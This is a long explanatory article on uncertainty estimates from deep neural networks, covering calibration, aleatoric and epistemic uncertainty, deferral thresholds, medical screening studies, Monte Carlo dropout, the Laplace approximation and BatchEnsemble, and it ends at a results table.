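# Uncertainty estimates from deep networks in high dimensions, and the safety methods that rely on them

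## Basic ideas about uncertainty estimates from neural networks

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function reproduces the answers in a collection of examples. The trained network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the animal in it. An uncertainty estimate is an additional number, or a probability distribution, that describes how likely the output is to be wrong, and by how much. Uncertainty estimates matter because people act on them. Rudner and Toner (2024) point out in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that a doctor would probably order different tests for a patient with a 30% chance of eye disease than for one with a 0.1% chance, even though neither is likely to have the disease.

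Many safety methods automate decisions of this kind. A car can rely more on its other sensors when its camera network's uncertainty estimate is high. A diagnostic program can pass a difficult scan to a doctor, and a robot can stop and ask for help. Engineers call such a handover deferral. All of these methods depend on how the uncertainty estimate is produced.

### How a network produces probabilities

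A classifier is a network that picks one label from a fixed list. It first gives each label a score, which can be any real number. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "fox" become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If every score doubles, the answer is still "cat", but its probability rises to 0.87. The highest probability, called the network's confidence, can therefore change a lot without changing the network's answers or its accuracy.

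Training ties a network's confidence to reality. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, note that this loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is lowest only when the stated probabilities equal the true ones. But that expectation is over the whole data distribution, and a network trains on a finite sample. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, describe how, once a large network classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly, training can still lower the loss by pushing the probabilities closer to 1. The network's confidence on new cases then exceeds its accuracy.

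A network that predicts a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, performs regression and has no softmax. Ordinarily it outputs one number and no uncertainty at all. The standard remedy, which *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2022) traces to work by Nix and Weigend in 1994, is to give the network a second output. The first output is then the mean μ of a bell curve and the second is its variance σ², and training minimises

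$$\frac{\log \sigma^2}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where *y* is the observed value. A large variance shrinks the penalty for a miss (the second term) but costs something in the first term. For a single observation the best compromise is a variance equal to the squared error, so over many similar inputs the second output comes to track the typical size of the errors. The training data contain no "correct variance" to copy. For inputs unlike anything in the data, the variance is an extrapolation, just as the mean is.

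### Calibration, distribution shift and unfamiliar inputs

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In the notation of Guo and colleagues, a classifier with prediction Ŷ and confidence P̂ is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

If a program that reads eye scans is calibrated, then eight in ten of the scans to which it gives an 80% chance of disease show a diseased eye. Guo and colleagues compared image classifiers and found that a five-layer design from 1998 had an average confidence close to its accuracy, while a more accurate 110-layer network was clearly overconfident. Newer networks have tended to be better calibrated, though some miscalibration persists.

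Calibration is a weaker property than it may sound, because it concerns groups of cases. Suppose 30% of a clinic's patients have a disease. A program that outputs "30%" for every patient is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help decide whom to treat. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) make a related point in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*: a patient wants to know how reliable the test is in her own case, which an average over patients does not measure.

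Calibration also depends on both the network and the data, so a network can lose it when the data change. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a network trained on and the data it meets in use. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car that learned on the roads of San Francisco and is then driven through a snowy Boston winter. Even if the network's probabilities matched the observed frequencies in San Francisco, they might not match them in Boston.

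An out-of-distribution input is one of a kind that the training data did not contain. The example here is a machine that reads handwritten zip codes and meets a squashed bug on the envelope. The softmax has to divide 100% among the ten digits, since it has no way to express "none of the above". Adding an eleventh label does not solve the problem, because nobody can collect training examples of everything that is not a digit. (The two ideas overlap. A street under snow is a new kind of input for the San Francisco car as well.)

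### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

*JUCAL* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the uncertainty that someone with perfect knowledge of the true distribution would still face. For example, a coin known to be fair has a 50% chance of landing heads, and no amount of study will improve the forecast for the next flip.

Now suppose a box holds two bent coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time, and somebody draws one without looking. The chance of heads on the first flip is again 50%, but most of the uncertainty now comes from not knowing which coin was drawn. This part is epistemic, meaning that it comes from not knowing the true relation between the situation and the outcome. If the first flip lands heads, the probability that the coin is the heads-heavy one rises from 50% to 90%, and the chance of heads on the next flip becomes 0.9 × 0.9 +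 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. After many flips, the identity of the coin is practically certain, and only the aleatoric uncertainty of a coin with a known bias remains.

Uncertainty can also be entirely epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman ask whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A reader who knows no Swahili would give each answer even odds, as with the fair coin, but could remove the uncertainty by checking a dictionary.

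A safety method may need to tell these cases apart, because deferring to an expert makes sense when the expert knows which coin it is but achieves little when the coin is fair. Textbooks often call the two kinds of uncertainty "irreducible" and "reducible", but *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes this shorthand.

### Splitting the total into two parts

The usual way to put numbers on the two kinds starts from several models of the same task, such as separately trained networks. Each model, or member, gives its own probabilities. The measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy, the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over the possible answers. It is 0 bits when one answer is certain and 1 bit when two answers are equally likely. For members with predictions p₁ to p_M and average prediction p̄,

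$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\text{disagreement}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) explain the reasoning behind this formula in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. If the right model were known, the only uncertainty left would be the entropy of its prediction. Since it is not known, the formula averages this entropy over the candidate models. The disagreement term is the total uncertainty minus that average. It is the mutual information between the answer and the model, and it equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) between each member's prediction and the average prediction.

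If two ensemble members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each member's own entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits. The difference, 0.531 bits, is the disagreement between them. If both members instead predict (0.5, 0.5), the total entropy and the average entropy are both 1 bit, so the disagreement is zero. The first pair corresponds to the box of bent coins and the second to the fair coin. Someone who saw only the averaged prediction could not tell them apart.

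| Predictions of the two members | Total (bits) | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| The same pair after one flip lands heads (weights 0.9 and 0.1) | 0.680 | 0.469 | 0.211 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |

Regression has a similar decomposition that uses variances. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) set out both versions. The total variance is the average of the members' variances (aleatoric) plus the variance of their means (epistemic). If two members forecast 20 and 26 degrees, each with a variance of 4, the total variance is 4 + 9 = 13.

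The arithmetic is correct, but researchers dispute whether the disagreement term measures epistemic uncertainty. Wimmer and colleagues object that it can rank states of knowledge in a strange order. A learner that considers every possible bias of a coin equally plausible seems to know nothing, yet the formula gives it only about 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. A learner that has narrowed the options to "always heads" or "always tails" gets the maximum of 1 bit, as in the last row of the table. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, use the same case to show that definitions in the literature conflict, since the second learner has almost no epistemic uncertainty left under a definition that counts the plausible models. They also cite experiments in which the estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty were almost interchangeable, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999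 across a wide range of methods. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, accordingly call the split a modelling convention, which seems right. A high disagreement score means that these members differ on this input, but separate evidence is needed to show that the score tracks a lack of knowledge.

### The Bayesian picture

Bayesian inference offers a principled answer to the question of which models to average. It begins with a prior, a probability distribution over all settings of the weights *w* before any data arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability that each setting gives to the training data *D*, and rescales the result so that it sums to one. The outcome is the posterior, the distribution over possible models after the training data have had their say. A prediction for a new input *x* then averages the predictions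 of all models, weighted by the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

The box of coins followed this recipe exactly, but it involved only two models, whereas a network has infinitely many. The exact calculation is infeasible for a network because the rescaling step and the average both run over every possible setting of the weights. Trying ten values for each weight in a tiny network of 100 weights would take 10¹⁰⁰ evaluations. Sampling from the posterior avoids the full sum but can still require an enormous amount of computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran a high-precision sampler on small image and text classifiers. They needed 512 specialised processors, and a single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. Samplers that need less computation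 have since improved, and Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that their computational demands now rival those of other methods. However, they say these samplers are typically used on networks with millions of weights, and that only crude approximations are feasible at billions.

In the experiments of Izmailov and colleagues, the carefully sampled networks did well on familiar data but surprisingly badly under distribution shift. So even with enough compute, a better approximation to the posterior does not by itself make predictions trustworthy in new conditions.

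Two approaches that need less computation are the most common in practice. In a deep ensemble, the user trains several networks separately on the same task, then averages and compares their predictions. The recipe of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues uses five networks by default. Monte Carlo dropout, proposed in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015), runs one network many times with random units switched off each time and estimates uncertainty from the spread of the results.

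### What "high-dimensional" means

The dimension of an input is the number of values needed to describe it. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, about the size of an icon, has three colour values per pixel and therefore 3,072 dimensions. Spaces of this size are almost entirely empty of data. Splitting the range of each value into a dark half and a bright half divides the image space into 2³⁰⁷² cells, a number with 925 digits, and a training set of a million images can occupy at most a million of them. Networks can learn from natural images because those images fill only a small part of the space. But because the space is so empty, a network's behaviour on most possible inputs, including its stated uncertainty, has never been checked against data.

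Outputs can be high-dimensional too. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 pieces, which is too many to compute the entropy by adding up every term. Programs have to estimate it from a sample of sentences, and *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) notes that this is difficult because improbable sentences, which samples seldom include, dominate the sum.

A network that analyses medical scans may label every voxel, the three-dimensional version of a pixel. In *Improving PET/CT-Based Whole-Body Lesion Segmentation Using Prediction Uncertainty-Augmented Models*, Biswas, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an ensemble to mark each voxel of a whole-body scan as tumour or not, and computed a map of epistemic uncertainty. Uncertainty was consistently high in voxels that the ensemble wrongly marked as tumour, but varied much more in tumour voxels that it missed.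 The map was therefore better at revealing false alarms than missed tumours, which a doctor might worry about more.

A robot's output is a sequence of actions. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) studies robot systems, some of which split each action into several dimensions, such as the rotation of the wrist or the closing of the gripper. In these systems, the network computes a separate softmax for each dimension at every time step, so seven dimensions and 100 steps produce 700 probability distributions. None of them is the probability that the robot will complete its task, which is what a supervisor wants to know. Zollo and Zemel average the probabilities of the chosen action values into a single score, then test whether that score matches the success rate, since averaging doesn't ensure that it will.

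A sequence of steps can be much less likely to succeed than any one of its steps. Suppose each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of succeeding. The whole sequence succeeds about 37% of the time if the errors are independent, but 99% of the time if they always occur together. The probabilities for the individual steps (the marginal probabilities) are the same in both cases, so distinguishing the cases requires a joint prediction, which gives a probability for the whole combination of outcomes.

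A safety method has to turn uncertainty estimates into actions. For example, a car might hand control to its driver whenever the disagreement among its networks exceeds 0.3 bits. The rule protects the driver only if disagreement above that threshold accompanies mistakes, both on the roads where engineers chose the threshold and on others, such as a snowy road in Boston. This raises the question of when a safety method can rely on an uncertainty estimate.

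## Stating what a safety method needs from the estimate

Whether a safety method can rely on an uncertainty estimate depends on how the method uses it. Engineers often ask for "calibrated uncertainty", but that phrase can refer to at least six requirements, and an estimate can meet one while failing another.

| Use of the estimate | What has to be right |
|---|---|
| Abstaining on the riskiest cases | The ranking of cases by risk |
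| Deferring when an error is too likely | The probabilities near the threshold |
| Deferring correctly for every kind of case | The probabilities within each subgroup |
| Raising an alarm | A rise on unfamiliar inputs |
| Bounding the probability that a plan causes harm | The joint probability of its steps |
| Penalising risky plans | The estimate at the very plans that an optimiser picks |

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 19 estimation methods on 13 tasks and found that none was best at everything. The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image lies from the training images in the network's internal representation, was the best at spotting corrupted images but poor at predicting which ordinary images the network would get wrong. Temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's scores by one number, made the probabilities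 much more accurate but separated right answers from wrong ones no better than the unscaled network did.

### Ranking cases by risk

A selective classifier is a network with a rule for withholding its least certain answers. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define it as a pair: a classifier, and a score *g* that states how confident the classifier is in each case. The system answers when *g* reaches a threshold τ and abstains otherwise. Each threshold gives two numbers:

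$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{cases with } g \ge \tau}{\text{all cases}} \qquad\qquad \text{risk} = \frac{\text{errors with } g \ge \tau}{\text{cases with } g \ge \tau}$$

The risk-coverage curve plots the second number against the first for every possible threshold. (In conformal prediction, "coverage" means something else: how often a set of answers contains the true one.)

Suppose a network makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and a team has time to review 100. If 40 of the errors are among the 100 least confident cases, the other 900 contain 10 errors, and the risk falls from 5% to 1.1%. Reviewing 100 random cases would catch about five errors and leave the risk among the rest at about 5%. A perfect ranking would put all 50 errors among the 100 reviewed cases. Rabanser and Papernot call the shortfall from this ideal the selective classification gap, which here is 1.1 percentage points at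 90% coverage.

This calculation used only the order of the cases. If every stated chance of error were ten times too low, the same 100 cases would still go to the reviewers, so recalibration that preserves the order cannot improve a selective classifier. Temperature scaling can change the order slightly when there are more than two labels, but in Rabanser and Papernot's experiments on small photographs it improved calibration and left the gap largely unchanged. A deep ensemble of five networks reduced the gap the most.

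Some of the gap comes from questions that have no clear answer rather than from the estimate. Rabanser and Papernot tested Gemma 3, a small language model from Google, on multiple-choice exam questions. The average gap over all coverage levels was 0.018 on the clearest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter.

### Deciding when to defer

When the number of reviews is fixed, a safety method only needs the estimate to rank cases by their chance of error. If the method must decide whether each review is worth paying for, it also needs the probability of error. Suppose an error costs 100 dollars, asking an expert costs 1 dollar, and the expert is always right. If the chance of error is *p*, acting without asking costs 100*p* dollars on average, so the system should defer to the expert whenever *p* exceeds 1%.

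Now suppose the network reports 0.5% for a group of cases where the truth is 5%. The rule lets it act, and the average cost is 5 per case instead of 1. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, derived a general formula for this kind of loss. With the costs above, it becomes

$$\text{loss per case} = \begin{cases} 100 \times |\,p_{\text{true}} - 0.01\,| & \text{if the report and the truth lie on opposite sides of 1\%} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

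which gives 100 × 0.04 = 4. A network that reports 20% where the truth is 60% is badly miscalibrated but loses nothing, because the system defers either way. An average calibration score, which is also a biased measurement in small samples, can therefore look bad when the decisions are fine and good when they are costly.

Misplaced trust is the more serious error, because it can waste up to 99 per case, while needless deferral wastes at most 1. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, worked out which threshold minimizes the worst-case loss when the probabilities may be off by a known amount. When the losses are lopsided, this threshold is more cautious than the textbook one. In a medical example they cite with similar losses, a missed colorectal cancer has a loss of 100, a cancer found early 11, and an unnecessary examination 1. Examining a sick person therefore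 reduces the loss by 89 and examining a healthy one adds 1, so the examination is worthwhile when the chance of cancer exceeds 1/90, or about 1.1%.

Real experts also make mistakes. If the expert is wrong in 2% of the deferred cases, asking costs 1 + 2 = 3 and the threshold rises to 3%. Setting the threshold properly requires the expert's error rate on the cases the system would defer, which are probably harder than average.

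The rule needs only one number per case, the chance that the network's top answer is wrong. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) proved that a user choosing between an answer and "I don't know" needs exactly this number to be calibrated, provided that all wrong answers are equally bad. If mistaking a melanoma for a mole is worse than the reverse, the user needs more of the probabilities to be right. Calibrating the full list of probabilities for every possible decision tends to take an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of labels, but the paper showed that calibration becomes feasible for decisions with a limited number of options.

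Moving the decision threshold can sometimes compensate for miscalibrated probabilities. Perez-Lebel and colleagues proved that it removes all of the loss from miscalibration if the true error rate never falls as the reported rate rises. If cases reported at 0.1% go wrong 1% of the time, a system that tolerates a 1% error rate should defer when the reported rate is above 0.1%. Finding the right threshold takes labelled data, as recalibration does.

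Moving the threshold does not help when the network gives the same report to cases that differ. Imagine 1,000 patients for whom a network reports a 0.8% chance of error, when the truth is 0.1% for half of them and 1.5% for the other half. The average is 0.8%, so the network is calibrated, but the system should have deferred the second half and no threshold can separate the two. Only further information about the patients can. Perez-Lebel and colleagues see promise in multicalibration, which adjusts the probabilities within many subgroups at once. In their experiments on language tasks it reduced losses further than ordinary recalibration, and it costs less than retraining the network. (Abstention can itself harm some groups when a network relies on shortcuts.)

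### How much data a threshold needs

Suppose a team checks *n* cases in which the system chose to act, and finds no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Confirming an error rate below 1% takes about 300 error-free cases, and confirming one below 0.1% takes about 3,000. A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the team would need about 4,700 cases for the 0.1% limit. Rabanser and Papernot recommend setting cautious thresholds with Clopper–Pearson bounds, which extend this calculation to any number of errors.

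These figures are minimums. A network with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without an error. Only cases in which the system acts count, so one that acts in 38% of cases must process about 7,900 to collect 3,000. The cases must also be independent, which 3,000 consecutive frames from one drive are not. If the team tries 20 thresholds and keeps one with no errors, that result is more likely to be due to chance than if it had tried only one, and a simple correction (dividing the 5% by 20) doubles the bound to 6/*n*. Most importantly, the cases must be the kind the system will meet in use, so 3,000 error-free cases from San Francisco do not establish a bound for Boston in the snow.

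A bound for the whole population may not hold within a subgroup. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, evaluated a Google system on the mammograms of 115,973 women in Britain. They estimate that it takes 150 to 200 cancers, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, to measure the share of a subgroup's cancers that the system finds to within five percentage points. Their subgroup of women with mixed ethnicity contained 21 cancers. Labels can also be slow to arrive. The researchers allowed up to 39 months of follow-up to establish whether a woman had cancer.

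### Alarms, plans and optimisers

An alarm for unfamiliar inputs serves a different purpose from a deferral rule, since an unfamiliar input can still be easy to classify. Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) showed this with fetal ultrasound in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*. The network of clinical interest identified the body part in an image. They also trained networks to recognise the scanner model, the image type and the mother's weight group, and computed uncertainty from each network in eight ways. Uncertainty from the scanner network was best at flagging images from other sites, including low-quality images from African clinics, but it was worse than the body-part network's own uncertainty at deciding which body-part answers to withhold. Wong and colleagues recommend judging a system that monitors for data shift by how well it detects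 shift, and one that refers patients to doctors by how well it abstains. Neither test can cover every case because, as Rudner and Toner note, nobody can verify in advance that an estimate will be right under novel conditions.

To guarantee that a plan causes harm with probability at most 1%, a safety method needs a bound for the whole plan. If only per-step probabilities of harm are available, their sum is a valid upper bound, whether or not the errors are independent. For example, if each of 100 steps has a 0.01% chance of causing harm, the plan's chance is at most 1%. But confirming a 0.01% chance for one kind of step takes about 30,000 cases without harm, and at 1% per step the bound is 100%, which is useless. A good joint prediction over all the steps can give a much tighter bound.

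Penalising uncertain plans places the hardest demand on the estimate, because the optimiser favours plans with high predicted rewards and low estimated uncertainty. Suppose the uncertainty estimate is right for 9,990 of 10,000 candidate plans but far too low for ten dangerous plans with high predicted rewards. The optimiser may still choose one of those ten, and a test on randomly drawn plans would probably miss the problem.

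### Deferral in breast cancer screening

A Dutch study of mammograms shows how a deferral rule can work. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes how Sarah Verboom and colleagues used 41,469 examinations of 15,522 women from the Dutch screening programme, in which two radiologists normally read each examination. In the proposed strategy, an AI model gives a probability of cancer and a measure of its uncertainty. If the uncertainty is low, the model's output alone determines whether the woman is recalled for further tests. Otherwise, two radiologists read the images as usual. The researchers split the women into two equal groups, set the thresholds on one and tested the strategy on the other. They chose the entropy of the average probability of cancer in the most suspicious region as the uncertainty measure.

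The model decided 38% of the examinations alone. The strategy would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for two radiologists, and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000, compared with 23.9. The uncertainty measure separated easy cases from hard ones. The AUC, which is the probability that the model scores a random examination with cancer above a random one without it, was 0.96 for examinations with low uncertainty and 0.87 for the rest. The system deferred examinations of younger women with dense breasts more often, so automation would have benefited them less.

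This is good evidence that deferral can save work, but the study tested it on past examinations, and both groups together contained only 332 cancers found at screening. A prospective study, which applies a strategy to patients as they arrive, is a stronger test. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes one from March 2026 in which radiologists read only about a third of the examinations and the AI system screened out the rest as low-risk. Cancer detection rose by 15%, but recalls rose by nearly as much.

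None of this required accurate probabilities. Verboom said that the model's probability of cancer is not always a good guide to its certainty, because deep networks tend to be overconfident. The strategy could still work because the researchers set its thresholds using known outcomes. Kelly and colleagues found that their system's scores were not perfectly calibrated as probabilities of disease, yet it detected 54% of the cancers that emerged during the follow-up period, compared with 44% for the first human reader.

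When the researchers ran the system silently at 12 sites, its AUC was 0.98, the same as on the old data. But the threshold, which they had set on data from years earlier, led to recall rates of 11.3% and 12.3% at the two screening services, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. They had to reset it after about two weeks, and they relied on recall rates to do so because the women's outcomes were not yet known.

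Rankings do not always hold up so well when the data change. Rabanser and Papernot found that the selective classification gap widened as they corrupted small photographs more heavily, and that it also widened on tissue slides from a different hospital. Mucsányi and colleagues saw a similar decline on small photographs. But on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection, most methods separated right from wrong answers almost as well as before, even when corruption had pushed the network's accuracy below 25%.

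## Getting an estimate from a single trained network

Training several networks multiplies the compute needed, which can be impractical for a large model, so many teams try to get an uncertainty estimate from one network. They can switch off parts of it at random (Monte Carlo dropout), work out how far its weights could move before it fits the data worse (the Laplace approximation), store several near-copies in it (BatchEnsemble), or train it to output its own uncertainty (evidential networks). All of these methods take less compute than a deep ensemble, but some produce estimates that do not depend on what the training data contained.

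### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a training technique. Each training step switches off each unit with probability *p* and multiplies the remaining units' signals by 1/(1 − *p*) to keep the average signal the same. Dropout is normally turned off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on when the network makes predictions. It passes the same input through the network many times, then uses the average of the outputs as the prediction and their spread as the uncertainty. A network already trained with dropout needs no further training, and the passes can run in parallel. With 50 passes, the sampling error in the standard deviation is roughly 10%.

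A single linear unit shows what the spread measures. Its output is the sum of *wᵢxᵢzᵢ*/(1 − *p*), where *wᵢ* is a weight, *xᵢ* an input, and *zᵢ* is 0 with probability *p* and 1 otherwise. The variance of *zᵢ* is *p*(1 − *p*). The terms are independent, so their variances add up:

$$\text{Var} = \sum_i \frac{w_i^2 x_i^2\, p(1-p)}{(1-p)^2} = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i w_i^2 x_i^2$$

If a unit has 100 inputs of 1, weights of 0.1 and *p* = 0.5, the mean is 10, the variance is 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1, and the standard deviation is 1. The formula does not include the number of training examples, so the standard deviation is 1 whether the unit learned its weights from a hundred examples or a million. It does depend on *p*, which the user chooses, and would be 0.33 with *p* = 0.1.

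The formula also doesn't depend on whether an input resembles the training data. Suppose every training input consisted of 100 ones, and a new input has 50 ones and 50 minus ones. The standard deviation is still 1, although the data contain no information about the right answer. For an input of all zeros, which is also unlike the training data, it is 0. The standard deviation measures how sensitive the output is to losing units. It indicates a lack of knowledge only if training makes that sensitivity low where data are plentiful and leaves it high elsewhere.

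Gal and Ghahramani showed that dropout training is a form of approximate Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which values at nearby inputs are usually closely related and values at distant inputs are not, so uncertainty grows away from the data. A deep Gaussian process stacks several of these. Its exact posterior is intractable, so the method looks for the closest match within a simpler family of distributions, here distributions over weight matrices with random columns set to zero. Ordinary dropout training with a penalty on large weights performs this search.

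With squared error, the average loss under dropout is the squared error of the mean prediction plus the variance of the predictions, so training reduces their spread at the training inputs but doesn't directly reduce it elsewhere. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Hawaii. Far beyond the last measurement, the predictions made no sense, but their spread was wide enough to show that they were unreliable.

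The amount of data does enter their full formula, which adds a constant 1/τ to the variance across passes:

$$\tau = \frac{(1-p)\,l^2}{2N\lambda}$$

Here *N* is the number of examples, λ is the strength of the weight penalty, and *l* encodes a prior assumption about how quickly the function varies. The term 1/τ represents noise in the observations and is the same for every input. If *N* grows from 100 to a million and λ stays fixed, 1/τ grows 10,000-fold, so the user has to reduce λ in proportion. As long as *p* is fixed, the approximation cannot converge to definite weights as the data grow, as a true posterior would, because each unit is still randomly switched on or off.

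Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested Monte Carlo dropout in small networks. They sampled 15, 50 or 150 noisy points from a wavy curve, leaving a gap in the middle, and fitted a Gaussian process, a Bayesian neural network and a dropout network with two layers of 32 units and *p* = 0.15. The 95% intervals of the Gaussian process and the Bayesian neural network were narrow near the data and wide in the gap and beyond the ends. The dropout network's intervals had about the same width everywhere, and the pattern held for four random starts.

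In a two-dimensional version with a hole in the data, the dropout network trained on 10,000 points and the Gaussian process on 500, which gave them a similar fit. The dropout variance was again constant, although the network's errors inside the hole were large. Pooling dropout networks with different starting weights widened the intervals in the gap, but this is an ensemble and takes as much computation as one. Djupskås and colleagues say that further experiments are needed before anyone rejects the method outright. Their results on toy problems refute the idea that dropout uncertainty reliably grows away from the data, but they don't rule out every use of it.

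Liu, Pagliardini and colleagues (2021), in *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, found the same weakness on a toy problem and on real datasets. Bayesian networks also failed in their experiments, unlike the one in the Norwegian study, so their performance probably depends on the prior and the approximation. Faster sampling does not address the problem. *Multi-level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) presents a way to estimate the dropout variance with less computation, but notes that this variance can be miscalibrated because of the dropout rate or the architecture.

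### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation does take the amount of data into account. It starts from the trained weights ŵ, which lie at a low point of the total loss *L*, summed over all examples and including a penalty from the prior. Close to such a point, the loss is approximately a parabola:

$$L(w) \approx L(\hat{w}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w-\hat{w})^\top H\,(w-\hat{w})$$

The Hessian *H*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. The posterior is proportional to *e*⁻ᴸ, so the parabola becomes a Gaussian centred on ŵ with covariance *H*⁻¹. This Gaussian is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide where the loss is flat. If *g* lists how much the output changes with each weight, the variance of the output is approximately *g*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*.

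The approximation is exact for the linear unit above. We assume that the noise in each observation has a standard deviation of 1 and that each weight has a prior variance of 1.

| Input and training data | Standard deviation from dropout (*p* = 0.5) | From Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ones, after 100 examples | 1 | 0.1 |
| 100 ones, after a million examples | 1 | 0.001 |
| 50 ones and 50 minus ones, after either | 1 | 10 |

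The training inputs determine only the sum of the weights. The other 99 directions in weight space keep their prior uncertainty, and the prediction for the unfamiliar input depends on one of those directions.

The Hessian is hard to work with because it has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. To get around this, Gillis and Trappenberg describe approximating the matrix by products of smaller ones or applying the method only to the last layer. A last layer that turns 512 features into ten scores has 5,120 weights and a Hessian of about 26 million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle. Fitting the Gaussian after training leaves the trained weights unchanged, and a closed-form version gives the uncertainty in one pass.

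The last-layer version treats the features as exact. If the earlier layers map a snowy street to the same features as a dry one, both images get the same variance. Even the full version covers only weights near one solution, though very different weights may fit the data equally well. In the survey by Gillis and Trappenberg, the methods that explore several such solutions consistently give the strongest uncertainty estimates, and all of them use multiple full networks.

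### Ensembles that share most of their weights

BatchEnsemble (2020) is designed to provide several ensemble members with few more weights than a single network. All members share a weight matrix *W*. Each member also has its own two lists of numbers, *r* and *s*, which rescale the rows and columns of *W*. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four BatchEnsemble members need 1,008,000 weights, compared with 4 million for four separate networks. The program can also compute all the members' predictions in a single batch.

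Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) compared BatchEnsemble with a single network, dropout and a deep ensemble in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*. For each method, they trained a standard 18-layer network five times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. They tested on ordinary photographs, heavily corrupted ones and pictures of house numbers, which are out-of-distribution inputs. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The AUC again measures ranking, this time of house numbers against ordinary photographs.

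| | Single network | Dropout | BatchEnsemble | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary photographs | 94.1% | 93.6% | 93.8% | 95.2% |
| Calibration error, ordinary | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.032 | 0.007 |
| Calibration error, corrupted | 0.323 | 0.251 | 0.308 | 0.206 |
| Disagreement, ordinary | – | 0.022 | 0.002 | 0.037 |
| Disagreement, house numbers | – | 0.122 | 0.010 | 0.277 |
| AUC for detecting house numbers | 0.893 | 0.884 | 0.888 | 0.924 |

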